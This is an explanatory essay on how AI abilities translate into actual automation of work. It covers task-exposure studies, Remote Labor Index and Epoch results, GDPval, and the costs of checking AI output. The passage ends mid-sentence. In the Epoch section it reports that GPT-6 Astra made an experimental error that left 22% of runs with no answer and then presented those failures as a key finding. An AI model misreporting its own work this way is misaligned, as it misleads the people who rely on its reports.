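# How AI capability becomes deployed automation in cognitive and physical work

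## What lies between a test score and automated work

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For two centuries it mostly meant machinery for repetitive production. Computers then took over calculation, record-keeping and other office work that programmers could spell out as rules. General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, trained mainly on text, images and code, now write software, draft contracts and analyse data, often as well as a professional. But employers have automated far less work than these abilities suggest, and even less manual work. A good test result shows that a machine can do a task under the tester's conditions. Before it does that task in an office or on a building site, it has to be dependable enough to work unsupervised and cost less than a person, and somebody has to decide to use it.

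### Terms

A task is one unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a translated letter or a fitted socket. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) distinguishes a task from a skill, which is a capability that a worker brings to tasks. A job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does. Much confusion about automation comes from mixing up tasks, which machines take over, with jobs, which employers hire and pay for.

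A task is cognitive if its inputs and outputs are information, so that someone could do it through a computer, and physical if it requires moving or handling things. Many jobs include both kinds. A nurse writes up patients' histories and places catheters, and an electrician calculates the load on a circuit and pulls cable through walls. A single task can also be both. O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, lists setting up, operating and monitoring ventilators and catheters as one task for acute care nurses. Software could monitor the ventilator's readings but could not connect the tubing.

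The same activity can also require physical work in one job but not in another. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of executing financial transactions, an O\*NET activity that an online merchant performs at a keyboard and a casino cashier performs in person, with cash.

Three more terms describe what machines can do and what they actually do. The capability frontier is the best performance that any AI system has shown on a kind of task, regardless of the system's cost or availability. Exposure is the share of tasks that a technology could in principle do or speed up, as judged by experts or an AI model. The deployed automation share is the share of work, measured by wages or hours, that machines actually do in place of people. If a lawyer uses a model to draft a contract in half the usual time, the task is fully exposed but adds nothing to the deployed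 share, because the lawyer is still doing it.

### From exposure to deployment

The deployed share is a sum over tasks:

D = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ × cᵢ × aᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of all wages that employers pay for task i, so the weights add up to 1. The factor rᵢ is the fraction of that work a machine can do reliably, without anyone redoing the result. The factor cᵢ is the fraction of the work the machine can do reliably for which it also costs less than a person, including the cost of checking and mistakes. The factor aᵢ is the fraction of the work meeting both conditions where users have adopted the machine. If any of these factors is zero, the task adds nothing to the sum.

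In a hypothetical economy, 60% of work, measured by wages, is exposed and divided into three equal blocks. The other 40% is physical work that no machine can yet do.

| Kind of work | Wage weight | Reliable | Cheaper | Adoption | Deployed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and routine writing | 20% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.4% |
| Analysis and software | 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Advice and coordination | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
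| Physical work | 40% | 0 | – | – | 0% |
| All work | 100% | | | | 8.3% |

Reliability cuts the 60% to 18%, cost cuts it to 14.8%, and adoption cuts it to 8.3%. Reliability causes the largest drop, but a factor's effect looks larger when it is subtracted first. A fairer comparison raises one factor at a time to 1 for the exposed work and leaves the others unchanged. Perfect reliability would raise the deployed share to 23.8%, universal adoption would raise it to 14.8%, and machines that were always cheaper than people would raise it only to 10%. Reliability is therefore the tightest constraint in both comparisons, but these numbers are invented, and with others it could easily be adoption.

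The sum has to be taken task by task because the factors tend to be correlated. In the example, the most reliable uses are also the cheapest and most popular, so multiplying the column averages would give about 7% instead of 8.3%.

A harder problem is that tasks depend on one another. A nurse learns what to write in the notes by examining the patient, so a machine that takes over the notes still needs someone to give it that information. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely fails if jobs cannot be broken down into separate tasks. The formula has the same weakness unless rᵢ describes the machine's performance within the whole job. Tests of complete projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance work, come closer to measuring that performance than tests of isolated questions do.

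### How researchers first measured the potential

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) offers one estimate of how much work could pass through a computer, though it was not about AI. In April 2020, with much of the United States under lockdown, Dingel and Neiman used O\*NET's surveys of working conditions to exclude every occupation whose answers clearly ruled out working from home, such as those involving daily outdoor work or a heavy reliance on operating vehicles or equipment. They then matched the remaining occupations to employment counts and found that 37% of US jobs could be done at home. These jobs accounted for 46% of wages, assuming everyone works the same hours. When they instead scored each occupation by their own judgement, they got 32% of jobs and 42% of wages.

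Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because their rule excludes only jobs that clearly can't be done at home. It counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and counting them as unable to would lower the total by about six percentage points. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day, far below the estimated potential.

The figure is also a poor measure of cognitive work because it counts only whole jobs. It classes 5% of healthcare practitioners' jobs and no construction jobs as doable from home, so it leaves out the notes a nurse writes and the quotes an electrician prepares. This problem became visible during the pandemic. In one online survey that Dingel and Neiman cite, people reported doing more than 60% of their working hours at home in early April 2020. Dingel and Neiman suggest this was partly because many people were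 doing parts of jobs that couldn't be done entirely from home. Online surveys probably also reach too many people who work at computers. The figure roughly indicates which jobs a machine without a body could take over entirely if it were capable enough, but it doesn't measure what AI can do.

Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked about AI directly and worked at the level of tasks. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality. "Equal" meant that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Human raters and the model GPT-4 then sorted O\*NET's tasks and activities into three main classes:

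- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or lowers the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through a chat window, is enough.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone falls short, but additional software that someone could build on top of it would be enough.

A separate label for tasks that need image capabilities went into E2 in the analysis.

By these ratings, about 15% of tasks were exposed to the model alone, and between 47% and 56% when the software was included. The preferred measure gives E1 tasks full credit and E2 tasks half. By that measure, 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. The share in the second group depends heavily on how much credit future software gets. Under the human ratings, it was 3% with no credit and 49% with full credit.

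These exposure ratings don't show whether the machine would replace the worker or help, what it would cost, or when people would adopt it, and Eloundou and colleagues don't forecast adoption. The ratings are also uncertain. The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they were judging, and they agreed with GPT-4 on only about two thirds of labels when all three classes were counted separately. Group averages can also hide large differences between occupations. Electricians belong to a group of medium-preparation occupations with a mean exposure of 0.26, but occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, as electricians typically do, average 0.04. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and tyre repairers.

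The 2023 raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. For *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi had seven AI models re-rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks, imagining a system that browses the web and works in ordinary office software. Although this system is more capable, their index puts only 23.0% of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, compared with 27.7% when they use GPT-4's 2023 ratings. The drop comes entirely from fitting the index to data on actual use; without that fit, the figure is 29.9%. Scores for individual occupations changed much more, with paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21.

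Most of the disagreement concerns E2, the class that depends on software nobody has built yet. Under the 2023 ratings, the number of highly exposed workers is 5.5 million if E2 gets no credit and 74.1 million if it gets full credit. Mouchel and colleagues regard the right credit as a choice that no data can settle. The credit is a guess about later steps in the chain, but it is part of a score that people read as a measure of the first step. Exposure scores from different studies also use different scales. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures, one of which ranges from −2.67 to 1.53 across occupations and another from 0 to 1.49, so a score of 0.5 on either does not mean 50% exposure.

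Recorded use looks far smaller than exposure. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match showed measurable use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This figure is a lower bound on AI use in general, because it covers one company's product, draws on queries from August and November 2025, and counts only tasks that cleared both a minimum volume and a minimum 2023 exposure score. It is not a lower bound on automation, because much of the use helps a person who still does the task. Nearly a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use have an exposure of zero in the new index. Most of those tasks involve some drafting or paperwork, but people spend most of their time on other parts of the work.

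### Which work goes first

Long before these ratings, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) illustrates it with chess. The university had computers that played at grandmaster level when somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only an unreliable machine for picking up the pieces.

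The ranking has held up well. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, inferred that computers could soon automate most informational needs and still leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people. Of these, only transport has begun to be automated in ordinary service, with driverless taxis. Moravec's dates were too early. In the 1991 essay, he expected the first general-purpose robots to arrive between 2000 and 2010 and to clean bathrooms, cook meals from fresh ingredients and tune cars. He thought a billion computations per second would be enough. Ordinary computers reached that speed around 2000, but such robots did not appear, so something besides computing power was missing.

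Since 1988, machines have also come closer to matching people in perception than in movement. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s. The paradox now holds most strongly for work done with the hands.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on but doesn't predict which will prove hard. He seems right about the popular version, which holds that whatever people find hard is easy for AI and the reverse. Moravec's own comparison was narrower and easier to check. Exposure ratings can't test it, though, because their assumptions give manual work a low score. Eloundou and colleagues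 told their raters to assume a worker with a laptop and no other physical tools, and Mouchel and colleagues ruled out sensors and actuators. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) builds the paradox into its scoring. Its ranking of management and science as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least, is therefore a prediction from the paradox, and testing that prediction requires evidence from robots.

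The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided tasks differently in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether the task is mental or manual, and nonroutine otherwise. Nonroutine tasks include those people can do without being able to explain how, such as driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine work such as record-keeping and repetitive assembly, make people more productive at nonroutine thinking such as medical diagnosis and legal writing, and have little effect on nonroutine manual work such as cleaning and truck driving.

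The first prediction fitted the computer age. On a scale where the 1960 average is 50, the routine cognitive content of American work fell from 51.8 in 1980 to 44.4 in 1998, while its nonroutine analytic content rose from 53.2 to 58.7. The prediction about manual work still holds for cleaners but is weakening for drivers. The line has failed for cognitive work, because language models learn from examples and can draft legal documents although nobody has written down the rules for doing so. Autor and colleagues allowed for this in a footnote that mentions neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part.

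Their forecast that computers would complement lawyers and doctors could still hold without that line. A model that halves the time a lawyer spends on a brief may make the lawyer more valuable, but an exposure score is the same whether the model helps the lawyer or replaces them. Much depends on whether the model can complete a whole piece of work without the lawyer.

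## How much digital work AI can finish alone

An AI model can do very well on benchmarks and still fail at paid work. Most benchmarks resemble exams. Each question contains everything needed to answer it and has one short correct answer, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts in minutes. Paid work usually starts with a client's request and a folder of files. Whoever does it must work out what the client wants, use several programs and hand over something the client will pay for.

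*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, offers some reasons for the gap. Test designers often choose tasks at the edge of what current models can do, so a higher score shows that a model beats its predecessors, not that it matches a person. Designers also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models towards a particular test. A more direct test is to give models whole pieces of real work and judge the results as a client or an employer would.

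### Tests made from real commissions

The broadest test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, or Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some work from elsewhere online, they had 240 projects.

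Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the job, and the finished work the professional delivered. The projects include jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio mixes and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself, receives the brief and the files. Three people independently compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. Work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still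 fall below professional standards, especially in design.

This standard is demanding, probably more so than an ordinary client's. Freelancers may well have chosen good past jobs to sell, and a second professional given the same brief wouldn't always match the first, so people would also score below 100%.

The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, so they could agree that often by chance. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues separately audited every piece of AI work that had passed, which is more reassuring.

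In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. The deployed automation share weights work by pay, and weighted that way, Manus's result falls to 1.2%, because the projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. To detect progress among agents that fail almost every project, Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare the agents' work directly and computed Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With the human professionals' rating fixed at 1,000, the agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally rated higher than older ones.

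Many of the failures were basic. Graders described 46% of the AI work as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupt or unusable files, and some work had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to the agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, particularly when checking means looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

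### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly in 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models, the best of which, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in a comparison Anthropic published in November, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* by the technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026). In a review of Anthropic's benchmark results, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) also singles out the gain on the index as large and important.

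| Model | Developer | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 21.3% |
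| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the improvement came from more generous test conditions. At first, an agent could spend at most $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It could operate the desktop by taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

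The Center also added a second agent to critique the work. It opens the finished files, compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back for revision until it finds nothing more to fix or the budget runs out. In the Center's experience, this improves the results because agents rarely find fault with their own work.

The Center hasn't yet studied the effect of spending separately, so the scores don't show how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models. But the new tools alone can't account for the rise, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had them too and stayed below 9%. Fable 5's larger budget probably explains little of its lead, because the Center set each limit so that most projects would finish before reaching it. The November result is harder to compare with July's because the setup may have changed again. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 and GPT-6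 Astra in the same set of results is better evidence that the model itself improved.

Press reports in July gave a slightly different figure for Fable 5, such as the 16.1% in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Chinese outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The difference hardly matters, because with only 240 projects, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. For the same reason, the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, but Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is too large to be easily explained by luck.

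From October 2025 to November 2026, the best score doubled about every three months. Hinchcliffe warns against extending that trend. One more doubling would bring the score to 83%, and a second would exceed 100%. The remaining projects may also be harder than those the agents have already completed.

The Index also includes an estimate of how much money the agents could save. Mazeika and colleagues call it "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing all the projects when each goes to the cheapest worker who can do it:

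autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) / Σ human cost

If the AI fails a project, the AI's cost counts as infinite, so the human price applies. Suppose three projects cost $200 each and an agent can complete one of them for $30. The total falls from $600 to $430, so autoflation is 28%. But this assumes the buyer knows in advance which project the agent will complete. A buyer who tries the agent on all three at $30 each, then pays people to do the two it failed, spends $490. That saves 18%, before counting the cost of checking the work.

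### Why the graders are still people

Having people grade every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI grader. It opens the agent's work and the professional's in ordinary applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. People had passed 3.3% of the combined work of four older models, and the Center set the grader's single passing threshold so that it passed about the same share.

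The grader then overestimated both of the newer models the Center tried it on. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8% and people passed 8.3%. GPT-5.5's percentages correspond to about 43 projects passed by the grader and 15 passed by people, so even if the grader's 43 included all 15, at least 28 of its passes were wrong.

The Center's explanation is that grading is itself difficult computer work. A grader has to open specialised files in the right program, use it competently and look at the result as a client would, and current models are weak at these things. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and malformed. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file and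 examine its geometry.

The choice of threshold probably made the problem worse. Older agents often failed in obvious ways, such as producing empty files or videos that stopped early, and a grader can learn to reject those without being able to judge professional quality. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so a threshold that worked for the old failures accepts work that only looks finished.

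The grader still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. An automated grader can therefore help show which model is better, but not how much work a client could hand over. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the automated grader for GDPval, its test of professional tasks. The Center notes that this grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and that OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

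Human graders may have a milder form of the same problem. In 2025 they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgement. That is enough time to spot a truncated video, but perhaps not to find a wrong dimension in an otherwise good floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to disagree more often as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

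### Why 65% of a rubric is a failed task

In a study by Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models were graded with rubrics that listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. In October 2026, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch could safely hand over a task only if a model scored 100%. The models failed by that standard, because Epoch would have sent back any of this work if an employee had submitted it.

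A piece of work is finished only when it meets all its important requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only 1.3% of attempts. Even with a 95% chance on each, it would meet all ten only 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands the brief will fail several together, but the gap between partial and complete success can still be very large. On a benchmark of legal work, Anthropic's Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 16.9% of tasks. These figures come from a Hacker News comment quoting the model's *System Card*.

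The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden. The legal figures are consistent with about 21 independent criteria per task. If the model's success rate on each criterion rose from 92% to 97%, the share of tasks it completed would triple, to about 53%. Something similar may have happened on the Remote Labor Index, where a fairly modest improvement in quality could make many projects acceptable to clients.

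The missing requirements also tend to be the difficult ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report containing that error could still meet most items on a rubric, but an experienced researcher would have to find the error before using any of the results.

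AI models are doing better on Epoch's tasks. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job, and the models failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test. Removing it makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but Epoch's choice of tasks then partly explains the finding that no task meets the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others, and again none met the standard for employees.

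Both tests require complete work. The Remote Labor Index covers many kinds of work and gives a success rate, while Epoch's test covers one small research organisation with unusual standards. But the models in Epoch's test had to find much of the relevant context themselves, as a new employee would, and the human graders knew exactly what the work was for.

### Professional tasks in small pieces

AI models do much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI designed GDPval with help from hundreds of experts, using realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, published in February 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 matched experts on these tasks soon after the test came out, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of projects and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.2%.

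Much of the difference comes from the size and type of the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as specific kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. They consider GDPval good evidence that AI can help professionals, but not a measure of whether AI can complete a project from start to finish. Someone who turns part of a job into a test question has already decided what needs doing and collected the necessary documents. In most professions, that preparation is a large part of the job. Even if a model could write every memo as well as a law firm's lawyers, the firm would still need someone to work out which memo a client needs.

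Epoch AI considers GDPval's approach fundamentally flawed because models reached expert level on it while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. That reasoning is not conclusive, because the economic effect also depends on cost and adoption and could have stayed small even if GDPval had measured the models' abilities perfectly. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index are stronger evidence of a flaw, because they come from the same models and don't depend on what companies decided to buy.

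Tests of short tasks and tests of longer projects can rank models differently. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still has a slight edge over Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval, although Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Longer projects may be needed to distinguish between models that both handle short tasks well.

Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. GDPval selects its fields by their weight in the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields where the best models are worth their price. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and leaves out government and property. GDPx is a reasonable way to follow the best models but a poor way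 to estimate how much of all work they can do, because it deliberately picks the fields where they matter most.

### Whether longer work is harder

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It uses tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows how long skilled people take, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

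p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes, so even a long time horizon doesn't mean a model can work unsupervised.

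The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long professionals reported taking to complete them, then compared the models' success rates. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The time horizon therefore has no useful meaning for these projects, because there is no length at which success drops from above 50% to below it.

According to the Center, the kind of work matters more than its length. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or test a real-time game, but current models can't do either. They need only minutes, though, for some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

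However, Anthropic reported in January 2026, in a study of how people use Claude, that the model's success rate falls as the time a person would need for a task increases. These findings are compatible if longer tasks are harder within one kind of work, but difficulty varies even more between kinds. A long coding project is harder than a short one because it has more steps where something can go wrong, but both may be easier for a model than a five-minute transcription. The time horizon is therefore a sensible measure of progress in software, but it does not reliably predict which other work AI will take over next.

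### Which digital work moves first

AI agents had their earliest successes on the Remote Labor Index in a few areas. In 2025, they matched or beat the professionals on some audio jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game or separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment. They also did well at designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, collecting data from websites and programming interactive charts. They struggled much more with architecture, game development and web development.

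Most of the successes needed only text, code or a single generated image or sound. The failures more often involved several files that had to be consistent with one another, or a result that someone could judge only by looking at it, moving through it or playing it. This pattern doesn't match the usual division between creative and routine work. By July 2026 models had improved at the kinds of work that had more often failed, but they hadn't mastered them. Fable 5 designed a far better ring than earlier models had, but its prongs were carelessly made, and the Center judged that no client would accept the design as finished.

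At Epoch, models did best at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. An agent can test code by running it, but has no similar test for whether a chart contains too much. AI seems to take over work first where an agent can find and correct its own mistakes, which would also explain why adding a critic helped on the Remote Labor Index.

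Anthropic estimated that Claude could already do much of the work in some occupations, including data entry clerk and database architect. Both jobs consist mainly of handling structured information, though they differ greatly in pay and training. The estimate combined the tasks people bring to Claude with its success rate and each task's importance.

The tests leave out a good deal of digital work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded search engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and back-end website programming, because graders couldn't easily judge it in a browser. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers the scores, since models are good at programming, but the other exclusions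 probably raise them.

Even the projects that remain are unusually easy to hand over. A client who hires a stranger online has already separated the job from the rest of the business and described it in writing. For the Index, the freelancer who had done the job then supplied a brief and files with everything needed to complete it. Companies tend to keep work in-house when it is harder to describe because it depends on knowing the customers or remembering why a colleague did something last year. The 41.3% automation rate therefore applies to work that companies could already send to a stranger, and the rate for the work they keep is likely to be lower.

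## When handing a task to a machine pays

An agent that completes 41% of its projects leaves 59% for somebody to redo. It can still be worth using if running it and checking its work cost little enough.

Call the cost of running the machine m, the cost of checking its work v, and the cost of having a person do the task h. Let p be the chance that the machine's work is acceptable, and suppose that a person does the whole task again whenever it isn't. The machine then saves money if

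m + v + (1 − p) × h < h

This simplifies to m + v < p × h. On average, the machine saves the buyer a fraction p of the human cost h, so running it (m) and checking its work (v) must together cost less than that saving.

Suppose a professional charges $500 for a task that an agent can attempt for $50. If the agent succeeds 41% of the time, as Claude Fable 5.2 does on the Remote Labor Index, the expected cost of having the professional redo failed work is 0.59 × $500, or $295. If checking the agent's work costs $50, the total is $395 and the client saves $105. If checking costs $200, the total is $545, which is $45 more than hiring the professional. The client breaks even when checking costs $155.

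The more checking costs, the more often an agent must succeed to save money. With $50 of checking, this agent pays for itself if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, but with $200 it must succeed more than 50% of the time. A programmer can often check code by running tests, while checking a legal memo may require reading every case it cites. A mediocre agent can therefore save money on code even if a better one loses money on memos. Clients can also raise p by handing over only the tasks they expect the agent to manage.

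### The same sum with measured costs

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, which would cost $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's version took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the cost of having an expert do the task.

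Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61%, the expected cost is $307 a task, and the model's cost advantage falls from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. With these review costs, a model has to succeed about 24% of the time to break even. GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons, would have raised the cost to about $402.

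Retrying GPT-5 after every failure improves the factor to 1.63, but only if each new attempt has the same 39% chance of succeeding. If the first attempt failed because the task was too hard for the model, the next will probably fail too.

The single-attempt figure is probably too low. It counts work as acceptable only if it beats the expert's, although graders who re-examined GPT-5's losing work most often called it acceptable but weaker. People can also repair a flawed draft instead of starting over. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the speedup at the other extreme, where every failed draft takes no time to fix. Review time alone then limits GPT-5's speedup to about 3.6 times, and even a perfect model that answered instantly would reach only 3.7. The true speedup for this way of working lies between 1.1 and 3.6 times.

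The price of the model hardly matters in these calculations, and newer models are not always cheaper. The GDPval figures imply about 7 cents a task for GPT-4o and more than ten times that for the newer GPT-5. Long projects cost far more. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150 for each project on the Remote Labor Index. An agent that spent that much on each project at the median price of $200 would need to succeed more than 75% of the time to save money, even if checking its work cost nothing.

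Having another model check the work can reduce the cost of checking, but that model also costs money to run. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports tests in which checking every step of a coding agent's work made a run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked run. Tripling the cost matters little for a 76-cent run, but for a $50 run it would use up nearly all of the $105 saving in the example, unless the checking also made the agent succeed more often or replaced some of the human review.

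*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this difference: abundant computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce expert time. If experts' wages rise faster than their checking speeds up, verification becomes more expensive even as it gets quicker. Similarly, in a simulation of computer security teams in *From Hype to ROI* (2026), adopting a language model pays mainly when analysts no longer have to re-check everything it does, which means accepting that some errors will get through.

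### Errors that get past the check

The formula so far assumes a perfect checker. In practice p is the share of work that the checker accepts, and some of that work is wrong. Let e be the extra share of tasks in which a serious error gets through, compared with having a person do the work, and let c be the cost of each such error. The condition becomes

m + v + (1 − p) × h + e × c < h

In the $500 example with cheap checking, the client saved $105 a task. If the agent lets a serious error through in an additional 5% of tasks, that saving disappears once each such error costs $2,100. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and recommends reporting it because outsiders can't know what a mistake costs a particular business.

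Lijo calculates how quickly errors must be corrected for AI to save time overall, using an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a problem chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so the tool saved time overall only if somebody could correct each extra error in less than about 47 minutes, which few clients could do after acting on bad advice.

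The GDPval savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Graders judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is at most about 1.8% of all tasks. The average saving was $54 a task, so if reviewers missed every catastrophic failure, an average cost of about $3,000 per failure would wipe out the saving. Reviewers would surely catch many of them, but a wrong diagnosis can cost much more than $3,000.

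More checking catches more errors, though with diminishing returns. In Lijo's model, checking is a search in which the chance of still not having found an error falls exponentially with time. It is worth checking at all only if the model's error rate exceeds

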